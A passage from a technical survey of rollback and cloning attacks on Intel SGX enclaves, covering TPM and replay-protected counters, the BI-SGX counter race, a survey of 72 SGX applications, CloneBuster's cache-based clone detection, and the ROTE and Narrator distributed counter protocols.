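A shortage of CSMEs in servers does not explain why Windows and Linux should differ on the same desktop computer. The same employee wrote that Intel no longer supported the service on any platform, but according to Intel's support page, the counters remained part of the Windows development kit and worked on Windows 10. Another forum user, SunnySun, asked why Linux had lost the service while Windows kept it, and suggested that the cause must be in software, not hardware.

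In its March 2026 release notes, Intel (2026) said it also expected to stop updating the Windows versions of the SGX development kit and platform software by the end of the year. According to Phoronix's *Intel SGX2 Support Coming With Linux 6.0*, Intel has deprecated SGX on desktop and laptop processors since the eleventh Core generation. The counters therefore need an older personal computer running Windows.

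The withdrawal had little effect on the problem of an untrusted cloud operator, because Intel's counters never covered rented servers. Intel states that enclaves on server hardware have no Platform Services Enclave, the component that provided the counters. The counters protected against the owner of a laptop, such as a customer who wants to play a rented film a second time.

### TPM counters

Intel notes that some cloud providers use a TPM for counters for enclaves on Linux servers. Many servers have a TPM, and the current standard, TPM 2.0, includes monotonic counters. But SGX never had a secure path to any TPM, as an Intel support employee also confirmed. The enclave has to send its commands through the untrusted application, so every message between the enclave and the chip passes through the host.

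Intel's page recommends this route and names two TPM commands that read the chip's clock. TPM2_GetTime can return a signed answer, but TPM2_ReadClock by default returns an unauthenticated one. An enclave that accepts an unauthenticated answer from the host's application gains no protection. A clock reading, like any timestamp, also cannot show whether a newer file exists.

A safe connection to a TPM counter takes more work:

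1. At its first start, the enclave checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip. It then creates a counter protected by a random password, which it sends to the chip in encrypted form. It seals the password and the chip's public key together with its own state.
2. For each update, the enclave requests an increment. It then requests a signed reading of the counter, which must include a new random number that the enclave has just chosen. It releases its reply only after it has received a valid reading of n + 1.
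3. At each restart, the enclave requests another signed reading in the same way and compares it with the number in the file.

The host can block these messages but cannot forge a reading. It could forward them to a chip in another building, but this would not help it roll back the state, because the sealed file identifies a specific chip and that chip's counter only goes up.

The password is necessary because the TPM can't identify an enclave by its code. Memoir could reserve part of the TPM's memory for one module because the TPM's registers held a measurement of the running software. SGX keeps an enclave's measurement in the processor, where the TPM can't read it. Without a password, any program on the host could raise the counter and make the newest file useless. The machine's owner can still erase the TPM, which stops the enclave but does not roll it back.

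Speed and wear remain the main limits. Matetic and colleagues concluded that TPMs have limitations similar to Intel's counters. Memoir's figures come from chips made around 2011 and do not set a limit for current ones, but TPM 2.0 still allows a chip to delay or refuse writes that arrive too fast. The signed readings take additional time.

To reduce wear, TPM 2.0 lets the chip hold a counter in ordinary memory and copy it to permanent memory only occasionally. After a sudden power cut, the chip moves the counter past any value it might have reached, so it never repeats a number. But the counter then no longer matches the number in the newest file. An enclave that requires a match loses its state, as it would after a crash under the raise-first order. Allowing a gap would avoid this, but the enclave would then also have to accept older files, because it cannot distinguish a skipped number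 from a missing update.

A physical TPM also stays with one main board. This matters little for SGX, because sealed SGX files are also tied to one machine, but it is a serious obstacle for virtual machines that a cloud operator moves between computers.

### Virtual TPMs and replay-protected flash

Cloud companies give virtual machines a virtual TPM, a program that accepts the same commands as the chip. Its counters are only as trustworthy as the storage that holds them. If the host runs the virtual TPM, it can roll back the file that holds the counters along with the disk.

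A virtual TPM can also run inside the isolated virtual machine, in a layer that the host cannot read or change. This protects its keys while it runs. When the virtual machine stops, the virtual TPM either loses its counters or has to save them on the host's disk, where they need protection against rollback just as the application's own file does. Some other device or service still has to confirm which version is the latest.

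Some storage chips have a region called a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), which is common in phones. The chip and its trusted user share a secret key. The chip counts the writes to the region, and every write request must carry an authentication code over the new data and the current count. If someone records a write request and sends it again, the chip rejects it because the count has increased. For reads, the user sends a random number, and the chip includes it in its authenticated answer.

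This is enough to build the counter protocol, and it protects a phone well because the manufacturer can install the key in a controlled setting. On a rented server, the first user has to send the key to the chip unencrypted, over a connection that the host controls. A host that records the key can later forge messages from both the enclave and the chip, and give the enclave any earlier state. The scheme works only if somebody other than the host installs the key and keeps the host from learning it, and a rented server does not by itself give an enclave's user proof of this.

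### SEV-SNP, TDX and AWS Nitro

The counters have not returned on processors that isolate whole virtual machines. Chu, Ponnapalli and colleagues point out in *Rollbaccine* (2025) that applications on these processors remain exposed to disk rollback.

AMD's SEV-SNP can give a virtual machine a key, derived from a secret in the processor, that it can use to seal files. It also reports the version of the processor's firmware, so a verifier can reject a machine running outdated firmware. Neither feature lets a virtual machine check whether its own disk is current.

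Intel's TDX has registers that software can extend but not set back, much like the TPM register that Memoir-Opt used. But the TDX registers reset to zero each time the virtual machine launches. Memoir-Opt's register kept its value between runs of the module while the computer stayed on, and a routine saved that value to permanent storage before shutdown. TDX has no comparable storage where a virtual machine could save its registers.

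Chu and colleagues' system, also called Rollbaccine, works below the application. It intercepts writes to the disk, replicates them, and restores lost state from the backups during recovery. Existing programs can use it without changes, but it has to keep its backups out of reach of the attack on the disk.

With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the customer splits an isolated virtual machine off from a rented one and treats the rented machine as the untrusted host. Amazon's hypervisor enforces the isolation, so the customer has to trust Amazon. The enclave has no permanent storage or network connection of its own, so everything it saves passes through the rented machine. It also has no built-in monotonic counter for its state, but a developer can have it open an encrypted connection to an Amazon database and keep the latest version number there. This requires little additional trust from a customer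 who already trusts Amazon with the isolation. It protects against an intruder or a dishonest administrator in the rented machine, but not against Amazon itself.

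## Cloning despite counters, and detecting clones through the cache

A counter that prevents rollback may not prevent cloning, because two instances can load the same latest file and use the same counter. Whether they can do harm depends on how the program reads the counter, increments it and seals its data. BI-SGX, an open-source system for computing on private medical data in the cloud, was still vulnerable to cloning after researchers added a counter to fix it and formally verified the fix.

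### The race in BI-SGX

A data owner, such as a patient, sends encrypted data to the BI-SGX enclave. The enclave decrypts the data, seals it and passes it to an outside database, which stores it under an index number. A researcher later sends the enclave an index and a function to compute. The enclave fetches the sealed data with that index, unseals it and returns the function's result.

In the original version, the untrusted database assigned the index, and the sealed file did not contain it. Jangid and colleagues found that a host could answer a request for one item with any other item, and the enclave would accept it. They proposed taking the index from a monotonic counter and sealing it with the data, so the enclave could compare the index with the researcher's request. They proved the repair correct with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols.

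Briongos and colleagues implemented this repair. For each upload, their enclave raised the counter, read it, and sealed the data with the value it had read. They then attacked it with two clones, E and E′. The counter starts at MC:

1. The host starts both instances and gives data item d to E and item d′ to E′.
2. E raises the counter to MC + 1, and the host pauses E before it can read the counter.
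3. E′ raises the counter to MC + 2.
4. The host lets both instances continue, and both read MC + 2.
5. E seals d with the number MC + 2, and E′ seals d′ with the same number.

The database now has two valid files for index MC + 2 and none for MC + 1. When a researcher requests MC + 2, the host chooses which file to supply, and it can choose differently for the next researcher. The host never restored an old file, and the counter worked correctly throughout.

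Briongos and colleagues synchronized the two instances by hand, but an attacker could do this with SGX-Step, a published tool that can interrupt an enclave after a single instruction. The developers of BI-SGX agreed to consider cloning in later releases.

The formal proof did not cover this case. Jangid and colleagues had proved that requests with different indexes lead to different data, but the attack produces different data for the same index, which their property allows. Their model also represents an upload as a single rule, and Tamarin treats each rule as one uninterrupted step, so a host in the model cannot pause E between raising and reading.

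### Raising and reading in one step

The race disappears if the increment call also returns the counter's new value. E then receives MC + 1 and E′ receives MC + 2, however long the host pauses either of them. Intel's counters could do this, since the increment call in Apache's Rust code for SGX has an output field for the counter's value. Jangid and colleagues had found a similar race in the blockchain software Sawtooth, whose developers fixed it by replacing a read with an increment.

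Unique numbers are enough for BI-SGX because its files are independent of each other, but they are not enough for an enclave with one continuous state. In the earlier example of the 100 coins, suppose both clones load file n and each pays out 60. One then seals its balance of 40 with the number n + 1 and the other seals its own with n + 2, so the numbers are unique even though the clones have paid out 120 coins in total.

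To prevent this, each clone must check, before releasing a payment, that the counter returned exactly one more than the number in its own state. The second clone receives n + 2 instead of n + 1 and stops. However, its attempt has left the counter at n + 2 while the newest valid file carries n + 1, so the account is now unusable. A conditional increment avoids this by raising the counter only if it still equals the number in the clone's state. The second clone's request then fails and leaves the counter unchanged.

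Even a conditional increment controls only the operations that use it, so a clone that receives only balance queries can keep reporting 100 coins. An enclave that saves no state may never use a counter.

### Fourteen of 72 applications

To find out how common the problem is, Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications. They published the results in 2023 and a more detailed account in January 2026. They took the applications from two public lists, one of SGX papers and one of open-source SGX projects, and left out libraries, frameworks, attacks and projects without design documentation. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues estimate in their slides about the survey, *Forking Attacks on SGX Applications are Real*, that the work took about two hours per application and 150 hours in total.

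An application counted as vulnerable only if the attacker could exploit the enclave's state in a meaningful way, so merely stopping the service did not count. By this standard, 14 of the 72 applications, or 19 per cent, were open to cloning:

| State and rollback protection | Applications open to cloning |
|---|---|
| Seals no state, so there is nothing to roll back | Aria, Avocado, Enclage, ObliDB, PrivaTube, STANlite, X-Search |
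| Seals state without rollback protection | CACIC, EnclaveCache, SGX-KMS, StealthDB |
| Seals state and uses counters against rollback | BI-SGX, NeXUS, ShieldStore |

BI-SGX is in the last row because of the repair that Jangid and colleagues proposed. Databases were the most vulnerable, with 9 of the 14 in the sample (64.3 per cent) open to cloning. Briongos and colleagues found that none of the 7 machine learning applications or 12 networking applications were vulnerable.

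These percentages come from two lists made up largely of research projects, and the rate among enclaves in commercial use could be quite different. Of the 72 applications, 42 had no complete open-source implementation, so the reviewers had to rely at least partly on the written design. They report implementing only one attack, on BI-SGX.

The vulnerable applications fall into three classes. Five are databases that keep their essential records in the enclave's working memory. Briongos and colleagues use Aria as their example. Two clients who share a set of customer records each attest an Aria enclave, but the host has connected them to different clones. Client A stores one value under a key, and client B stores another under the same key. Both receive confirmation, but when A reads the key again, it gets its own old value. Aria has a counter for each entry, with a hash over all the counters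 in the enclave's memory, but each clone has its own memory and therefore its own consistent set of counters.

Seven applications, including BI-SGX, seal their state so they can resume after a restart. Their clones can start from the same data, which lets the host imitate a rollback. The host starts two instances from the same file and connects a client to one of them. After the client updates a value, the host breaks the connection and directs the client to the second instance. The client assumes the enclave crashed and restarted, attests it successfully, and reads the value from before the update.

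The remaining two, X-Search and PrivaTube, are proxies that hide which user made which request. PrivaTube's enclave receives encrypted requests for video segments from many users and forwards them, so the video server cannot match requests to users. If the host gives each user a separate clone, every user still receives the right video and no record is inconsistent, but each clone's requests come from only one user and can be matched to that user. A cap on the number of running clones could prevent this.

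### Using counters to watch for clones

An enclave can also use a counter to detect other instances. In the method Wilde and colleagues describe in their slides, the enclave raises the counter when it starts, stores the new value and periodically checks that the counter has not changed. If a second instance starts, it raises the counter again and the first instance stops at its next check, so the newest instance always survives.

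Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Proof of Luck*, built this check into a blockchain that chooses its next block of transactions by lottery. Each participant's enclave draws a random number, and the luckiest number wins. Clones would give a participant extra draws, so the enclave follows this procedure:

1. When it starts, it raises its counter and remembers the value.
2. When a round begins, it notes the time. It will not draw until a fixed period has passed, for which Milutinovic and colleagues propose 15 seconds.
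3. It draws a number and waits again, for longer if the number is unlucky.
4. It reads the counter. If the value has changed, it releases nothing. Otherwise it signs the number.

Starting a second instance during a round makes the first one's draw worthless. Starting it afterwards means waiting another 15 seconds.

This works only if both instances use the same counter. If the host withholds the sealed file, the second instance creates its own counter and leaves the first instance's counter unchanged. Milutinovic and colleagues therefore suggest that the enclave try to create as many counters as SGX allows, which at the time was 256 per enclave identity. If another instance already holds them, the attempt fails.

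Briongos and colleagues write that Proof of Luck reserves every counter on the machine, leaving none for other applications. It may instead use up only its own enclave's quota, since Milutinovic and colleagues describe the quota as applying to each enclave identity, and Apache's documentation also describes a limit on how many counters an enclave can create. If creating a counter takes as long as the increments that Matetic and colleagues timed, creating 256 takes between 20 and 64 seconds. If creating each counter takes one write to memory, about 4,100 starts would wear out the memory of their test machine.

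Crashes also cause problems because the reserved counters survive them. The restarted enclave finds its quota full and cannot determine whether the counters belong to a crashed instance or a running one. It could have sealed their identifiers in a file so that it could delete them later, but a clone can open the same file and delete them too. For cases where the identifiers are unavailable, Apache's documentation suggests reinstalling the SGX platform software, which deletes the counters of all enclaves on the system. A dishonest host can do this while an instance is running. A second instance then finds the whole quota free, and the first does not detect this until it next reads its counter.

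The enclave cannot check the counter continuously because reads are slow. According to Apache's documentation, SGX also limits the rate of counter operations and may refuse them for several minutes if an enclave exceeds the limit. Any number of clones can run between checks. This is harmless in Proof of Luck, where only the signed number matters and the enclave checks the counter just before signing, but it would make a cap on running copies unenforceable. Rented servers never had these counters.

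Milutinovic and colleagues also describe a way to limit what clones can gain from a verifier without stopping them from running. SGX's older signature scheme could attach to each attestation a pseudonym computed from the processor's key and a name that the verifier specifies. Two attestations from one processor for the same name carry the same pseudonym, so the blockchain can accept just one of them per round. Intel shut down the attestation service for that scheme in 2025.

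### How CloneBuster detects a clone

Clones on one machine share its hardware even if the host keeps their messages apart. CloneBuster, which Briongos and colleagues presented alongside their 2023 survey, detects clones through the processor's cache, without a counter or an outside party.

A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. All the cores of a processor share its largest cache, and so do enclaves and ordinary programs. The cache is divided into many sets, each with a fixed number W of slots, called ways, that hold one 64-byte line each. The address of a piece of data determines which set it can occupy. When a set is full, new data replaces older data, and the next access to the older data is noticeably slower because it has to come from main memory.

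Each instance running CloneBuster fills part of certain cache sets with its own data, then reads the data repeatedly and times every access. Instances of the same program use the same sets. If a set has 16 ways and each instance fills 12, one instance fits, but two need 24, so they keep evicting each other's data and both measure slow accesses.

The host must not be able to steer two clones to different cache sets. On the processors that Briongos and colleagues consider, ten bits of a memory address select the set within each section of the cache. The enclave controls six and the operating system the other four. CloneBuster fixes the enclave's six bits and watches all 2⁴ = 16 sets that the operating system could select with its four. The six bits allow 2⁶ = 64 such groups, so different programs can use different groups and avoid setting off each other's alarms.

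The enclave first has to find memory addresses that fill these sets. An existing method assumed that the operating system gives an enclave one continuous block of physical memory. Briongos and colleagues used a logic solver to find several other layouts that would pass the available tests for a continuous block. With such a layout, a host could make one clone watch set 0 and another watch set 1023. CloneBuster instead uses a timing effect in the processor that reveals whether two addresses have the same last 20 bits. It uses this effect to group the addresses in 24 megabytes of memory, twice the size of the test machine's cache. The enclave should refuse to run if any group is missing.

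Timing the accesses requires a clock, which the first version of SGX does not provide to enclaves. CloneBuster therefore runs a second thread that only counts upwards. The main thread reads this count before and after each access and classifies the access as fast or slow. It collects a window of w consecutive results and reports a clone if the number of slow accesses in the window exceeds a threshold.

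This also works if the clones take turns. In the BI-SGX attack, E fills the cache sets before the host pauses it. E′ then runs and replaces E's data with its own. When E resumes, it finds its data gone and can refuse to seal.

### Allowing N copies

CloneBuster can also allow several instances and report a clone only when there is one too many. Let m be the number of ways that each instance fills in every set. N instances must fit without disturbing each other, which requires N × m ≤ W. One more instance must not fit, which requires (N + 1) × m > W. Together these conditions give

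W/(N + 1) < m ≤ W/N

Since m has to be a whole number, some limits are impossible. For W = 16:

| Allowed copies N | 16/(N + 1) | 16/N | Possible m |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 8 | 6 to 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.33 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 2.67 | none |
| 7 | 2 | 2.29 | none |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |

The alarm goes off at the sixth instance if each instance fills three ways, and at the ninth if each fills two. There is no setting in between, so the limit can't be 6 or 7. The same arithmetic rules out every limit from 9 to 15.

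An instance can also estimate how many others are running by lowering m step by step. Briongos and colleagues suggest starting at 12. If the alarm goes off, the instance tries 8, then 5, and so on until the alarms stop.

The experiments covered limits of two to five copies. Each instance's counting thread needs its own physical core, because two threads sharing a core disturb the clock. The test processor had six physical cores (12 virtual), just enough to run five permitted copies and one over the limit. The limits of 8 and 16 were calculated, and this machine could not have tested them.

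### Accuracy and cost

The test machine had an Intel Xeon E-2176G processor with a 12-megabyte, 16-way cache. For each setting, Briongos and colleagues collected 100,000 samples with a clone running and 100,000 without. They report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines missed clones and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of clones detected, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of missed clones. A perfect detector scores 1.

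With one permitted instance and m = 12, the score was 0.906 when CloneBuster judged each access separately and 0.999 when it used windows of 1,024 accesses. Running a video encoder in the background to put pressure on the cache lowered the long-window score to 0.994. Filling all 16 ways made the detector more sensitive to other programs and lowered this score further, to 0.982. In a separate test with the BI-SGX attack, the score reached 0.999 even with the encoder running.

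Scores were lower when CloneBuster distinguished N copies from N + 1. With windows of 256 accesses and no other programs running, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. The lowest score with that window size was 0.931, for a limit of two copies with image-processing software running in the background. With shorter windows, the lowest score was 0.917.

CloneBuster is fast: a window of 256 accesses takes about 115,000 processor cycles, or some 31 microseconds on this machine, while an RSA-2048 signature takes 17.4 million cycles. But with m = 12 and no other programs running, it raised a false alarm in 0.3 per cent of windows of this length. An enclave that checked continuously would go through about 32,000 windows a second and, at that rate, raise nearly 100 false alarms a second.

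Briongos and colleagues let the developer decide what the enclave does after an alarm, though they expect it to halt. An enclave that halted at the first alarm would hardly run at all. It could instead wait for five alarms in a row, which would occur falsely about once in four years if errors in different windows were independent. They are probably not independent, because another program that uses the cache heavily can affect many successive windows. False alarms matter much less for a short critical step, such as the one between raising a counter and sealing a file, but a cap on the number of running copies would require monitoring for as long as the program runs.

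CloneBuster adds about 800 lines of code to the enclave. The 2023 paper reports a maximum slowdown of 4 per cent, but in its detailed results with m = 12, throughput fell by an average of 4.8 per cent for a set of cryptographic programs and 4.2 per cent for BI-SGX. In their conference slides, Briongos and colleagues say the slowdown is less than 5 per cent. The counting thread also keeps part of the processor constantly busy, although the second version of SGX gives enclaves a precise clock, which could make this thread unnecessary.

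### What the host can still do

CloneBuster detects only clones on the same machine. This is enough for an SGX enclave that depends on a sealed file, because another processor cannot open the file. But seven of the 14 vulnerable applications seal no state, and the host can run their clones on separate machines. Each PrivaTube user would attest a genuine proxy with the right measurement, and no two proxies would share a cache. To notice the clones, users would have to compare which processors had signed their attestations.

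The enclave also needs correct information about the processor, including the number of ways in each cache set. If a host passed off a 24-way cache as a 16-way one, two clones that fill 12 ways each would fit side by side, unless the enclave noticed the mismatch while preparing its addresses. Briongos and colleagues argue that a cloud company would not risk its reputation by lying about its processors. They designed CloneBuster against an attacker who controls the operating system and explicitly excluded a malicious cloud provider. Their attacker is therefore weaker than the one usually assumed for enclaves, where the operator may also be dishonest.

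A host can cause false alarms at will by filling the watched cache sets with its own data. In one experiment with windows of 64 accesses, CloneBuster always raised an alarm when the operating system disturbed more than 768 cache lines, and rarely when it disturbed fewer than 192. This noise did not help the host hide clones, as CloneBuster still missed at most 0.9 per cent of them. Briongos and colleagues treat false alarms as denial of service, which a host can cause anyway by switching off the enclave.

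Another drawback of using the alarm to enforce a cap is that it does not identify the surplus copy. When instance N + 1 starts, the instances that were already running lose cache data too. If all of them halt, one unauthorized start shuts down every authorized copy. Choosing which copy to stop requires a record of which ones are authorized.

The host can also slow down the counting thread that serves as the clock, which can make a slow access look fast and hide a clone. The 2023 version does not handle this attack. Briongos and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever the clock gives an abnormal reading, and they confirmed that the clock appeared to stand still when other threads shared its core. But an ordinary operating system also interrupts threads when a machine is busy, so an enclave with this rule would need dedicated cores.

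A host might also pause the clones only occasionally, at moments chosen to avoid detection. Briongos and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether CloneBuster can detect all such strategies. Yet they conclude that a malicious operating system cannot start clones without detection, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports.

CloneBuster depends on details of the cache that change between processor generations. The tested processor has an inclusive cache, meaning that the large shared cache also contains everything in the cores' private caches. Briongos and colleagues expected newer server processors not to have inclusive caches, but they cite a published technique that might let CloneBuster work without one. They also discuss a feature that lets an operating system divide the cache between programs, which SGX processors did not offer at the time. They speculate that dividing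 the cache while clones were running would set off CloneBuster's alarm, but they could not test this.

CloneBuster detects clones through cache timing, which attackers can also use to steal secrets from enclaves. A processor that fully separated its enclaves' use of the cache would close this leak, but it would also prevent clones from detecting each other.

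## ROTE: counters kept by a group of machines

Matetic and colleagues, whose tests showed that Intel's counters were slow and wore out quickly, designed ROTE to replace them. ROTE keeps each machine's counter in the working memory of several other machines. Working memory is fast and does not wear out, and a host that restarts one machine erases only one copy of the counter. But the machines need a rule for when to treat a new value as stored, and somebody has to set up the group.

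Every machine in the group runs a rollback enclave, a system service that manages counters for all the application enclaves on that machine. It keeps one table with a counter for each local application and another with a counter for each of the other rollback enclaves. It also raises its own counter whenever it raises one for an application, so the other machines store only a single number for it, however many applications it serves.

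### An update in two rounds

Suppose an application enclave on machine A has a new state to save. In the protocol that Matetic and colleagues describe:

1. The application sends A's rollback enclave a request to raise its counter.
2. The rollback enclave raises the application's counter and its own, and signs its own new value.
3. It sends the signed value to the rollback enclaves on the other machines.
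4. Each of them records the value in its table and sends back a copy, called an echo.
5. Once A's rollback enclave has enough echoes, it returns each one to its sender.
6. Each sender compares the returned echo with its own memory. If they match, it sends a final acknowledgement.
7. Once A's rollback enclave has enough acknowledgements, it seals its own state and gives the application the new number.
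8. The application seals its state together with that number and releases its reply.

The number of machines that must answer in each round is called the quorum.

Steps 3 and 4 would be enough if those machines never restarted. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) explains that ordinary broadcast protocols of this type use one round. ROTE needs two because its members can lose their memory and recover it from each other, which an attacker can exploit.

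For example, suppose machines B, C, D and E store A's number and the quorum is three. All four hold 4, and A now sends out 5.

- The 5 reaches B, which echoes it. The operator restarts B. B's memory is empty, so it fetches A's number from C, D and E, which all still hold 4.
- The 5 reaches C, which echoes it. The operator restarts C, which recovers 4 from B, D and E.
- The 5 reaches D, which echoes it. The operator holds back the message to E.

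A has its three echoes, but only D still holds 5. If A released its reply now, the operator could restart A, let through only the answers from B, C and E, and supply the file with number 4. The operator could do this without breaking into a processor or having two machines down at the same time.

The second round prevents this because B and C have no record of the echoes that A returns to them. They send no acknowledgement, so A does not continue. Three acknowledgements would prove that three machines all held the new number when A began the second round. From then on, if one machine restarts while the others keep running, it finds the number on at least one of them.

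ROTE raises the counter before the application seals its file, so the application can lose its state if a crash occurs between steps 7 and 8, as with the raise-first order on a single machine. Niu and colleagues conclude that ROTE cannot guarantee that an application recovers, even when all parties are honest.

### A restart

A restarted application opens the file the host supplies and requests its current number from the local rollback enclave. Before answering, the rollback enclave checks with the group that its table is up to date. The application continues only if the number it receives matches the one in the file.

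If the rollback enclave has restarted, it first sets up new session keys with the other members, because it lost the old ones. It then requests the counter values they hold for itself and for everyone else, and compares the highest value for itself with the one in its sealed file. If the file is older, it refuses to continue. A dishonest member can send an old value but cannot invent a higher one, because A signs each value.

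The session keys also deal with clones of the rollback enclave. According to Niu and colleagues, who adopted a similar mechanism, each key works as an identity, so only one instance per machine can exchange messages with the group. When a newer instance joins, the older one's keys go out of date. The older instance can keep running but gets no usable answer from the group, so the mechanism limits each machine to one useful instance without limiting how many run.

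### How large the group must be

Let n be the number of machines that store A's number. Up to u of them may be unreachable, and the attacker may have compromised up to f of them, for instance by extracting a processor's keys.

An update has to finish even when u machines are silent, so the quorum q can be at most n − u. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n machines. To be sure that a restarted enclave hears the latest number, the quorum it reads from must share at least one sound machine with the quorum that stored the number. This requires

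2q − n ≥ f + 1

Setting q = n − u turns the condition into n − 2u ≥ f + 1, so the smallest group is

n = f + 2u + 1, with q = f + u + 1

For f = 1 and u = 1, this gives four machines and a quorum of three. Suppose B, C and D stored the latest value, and a restarted enclave later receives replies from C, D and E. The two quorums share C and D. If D is compromised and reports an old value, C still reports the latest one, and the enclave uses the higher value.

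| Compromised f | Unreachable u | Machines n | Quorum q | Shared by any two quorums |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

### Speed, and what a power cut does

On a local network, Matetic and colleagues measured 1 to 2 milliseconds per update, compared with 80 to 250 for Intel's counters. They tested groups of up to four machines and simulated groups of up to 20, where the delay stayed at about 3 milliseconds or less. For groups of two to six machines in different parts of the world, delays ranged from 200 to 1,400 milliseconds. A widely spread group is therefore no faster than the hardware counters it replaces, though it still avoids their wear.

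ROTE's speed depends on putting the machines close together, where they are likely to share an operator and a power supply. In a group of four with a quorum of three, if two machines lose their memory at the same time, the remaining two are too few to restore them. The group then cannot confirm any application's state, so none of the applications that depend on the group can continue.

Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. Rolling back a single bank account, for example, would require resetting all the machines at once. Briongos and colleagues reported in 2026 that in two of the 72 SGX applications they reviewed, rollback attacks are dismissed on the ground that ROTE can mitigate them.

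The claim did not hold for the protocol as published. Niu and colleagues found that an adversary could use ROTE's restart procedure to create two groups running in parallel, and then roll back or fork applications. In their repair, a member that receives a request for new session keys first contacts the others using its existing keys, to check that it still belongs to the group. It accepts the newcomer only if it and the members that respond form a majority. An instance that the group has already replaced can then no longer help build a second group. Matetic and colleagues had said in their 2017 talk that they kept finding new attacks during the project and had to change the core design, so it isn't very surprising that they missed one.

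*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for analysing private data in enclaves, notes that ROTE has no mechanism for changing the group's membership and calls such a mechanism critical for production systems.

### Creating only one group

Even a perfect restart procedure works only if there was just one group to begin with. A host could start two rollback enclaves on each machine, form two complete groups, and connect one clone of a banking application to each. Both groups would follow the protocol correctly, and each would confirm that its own clone had the latest balance.

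So the cloning problem also applies to the group that keeps the counters. Briongos and colleagues point out that some remedies based on a trusted third party are open to cloning during set-up unless another trusted party takes part. In ROTE that party is an administrator who initializes the group. The administrator needs to be honest only then, but a customer who doesn't trust the cloud company can hardly accept one of its employees in that role.

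Narrator, the system that Niu and colleagues built, replaces the administrator with a blockchain. Recording every state update on a blockchain would also prevent forks, and others had proposed it, but a transaction could take up to an hour on Bitcoin and cost $1.60 on average when Niu and colleagues wrote. Narrator uses the blockchain only once per machine, at set-up:

1. One of the group's enclaves, the leader, exchanges attestations with each of the others, so that all of them know they run the same code.
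2. Each enclave generates a key pair. The leader collects the public keys and sends everyone the full list.
3. Each enclave derives an identifier from its sealing key and looks it up on the blockchain. If it finds a record, it stops.
4. Otherwise it writes a record under that identifier, containing a hash of the list of keys. It begins work only when it receives proof that the blockchain has accepted the record.

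Clones on one processor share a sealing key, so they produce the same identifier, and the blockchain accepts it only once. The host controls the network connection and could answer the lookup in step 3 with an outdated copy of the blockchain, but a second clone's write in step 4 would still fail.

An enclave that crashes between sending its record and receiving the proof can never be initialized on that processor, because the blockchain already has a record and a crash looks the same as an attempt to start a second group. Niu and colleagues accept this because set-up happens only once.

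The records rule out a second group on the same processors, but these four steps do not prevent an operator with ten processors from forming two separate groups of five. This does little harm to an application that depends on a sealed file, but an application that starts without one could run under both groups. Every instance would have to use the same group to enforce a cap across a whole data centre.

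Under Niu and colleagues' definition of fork protection, if two instances start from the same state and both advance, they must reach the same next state. To enforce this, an application sends a summary of its current state with each update, and the group rejects the update if the summary is out of date, much like the conditional increment described earlier. Two clones that take the same steps satisfy the definition, so it guarantees a single history but does not limit how many instances are running.

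### Narrator's performance

Like Memoir, Narrator stores a hash of the state and the request instead of the number that ROTE stores, so a deterministic application can recover from a crash. Narrator also assumes that the attacker cannot break into any processor, so f = 0 and ROTE's formula gives Narrator's group size, n = 2u + 1.

Niu and colleagues tested it on four desktop computers, running several members on one computer for the larger groups. With 10 kilobytes of state, a write took 3.87 milliseconds in a group of three and 5.88 in a group of 11. On a simulated wide-area network with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, writes took between 44 and 51 milliseconds, or a little over two round trips.

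| Group of five, 10 kilobytes of state | Updates per second |
|---|---:|
| TPM counter | 81 |
| ROTE | 231 |
| Narrator, basic version | 231 |
| Narrator, optimized, batches of 10 | 1,730 |
| Narrator, optimized, batches of 60 | 5,880 |

The optimized version is about 25 times as fast as ROTE because it processes many applications' updates together and combines the second round of one update with the first round of the next. The basic version is no faster than ROTE. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that batching would work in ROTE too. They did not implement or time the blockchain step, which replaces the administrator.

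### Why three machines are not enough

A single application's counter is relatively easy to store because only that application raises it. As Niu and colleagues point out, each application can order its own updates without having to agree with the others. A cap on running instances is harder to store because two instances can both read that one place is free and both write that it is now taken. The group then has to agree on which of them got it.

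Computer scientists have studied this kind of agreement since the 1980s. Each machine starts with an input, and all honest machines must settle on the same value. Under partial synchrony, messages can take arbitrarily long at first but eventually arrive within some fixed time. A classic result from 1988 is that agreement is then impossible if an attacker controls f ≥ n/3 of the n machines and can make them behave in any way.

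A post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts proves that the limit remains f ≥ n/3 even when the machines use enclaves, if the attacker can roll them back. In this version, a corrupted machine always runs the correct program, and the attacker can only block its messages and reset it to its initial state.

The attack involves three machines, A, B and C. A and C are honest and start with inputs 1 and 0, respectively. The attacker controls B's host, and messages between A and C happen to be very slow.

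1. The host starts B with input 1 and lets it exchange messages only with A.
2. To A, it looks as though C has crashed. The protocol has to work with one machine missing, so A and B decide without C. Both have input 1, and they settle on 1.
3. The host resets B, gives it input 0 and lets it exchange messages only with C.
4. To C, it looks as though A has crashed. B and C settle on 0.

A and C are both honest and have reached different decisions. Waiting longer would not have prevented this, because neither can tell a slow machine from a dead one. With four machines, a decision requires three, and any two groups of three share at least two machines. The attacker can reset only one of those, and the other still has its record of the earlier decision.

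The post applies the same limit to ROTE. A malicious machine can always stay silent, so ROTE can guarantee progress only if u is at least f. Setting u = f in its formula gives n = 3f + 1. A smaller u would save machines, but f silent ones could then stop the service. (Some systems manage with 2f + 1 by giving every restarted enclave a new identity, which the group must admit before it counts.)

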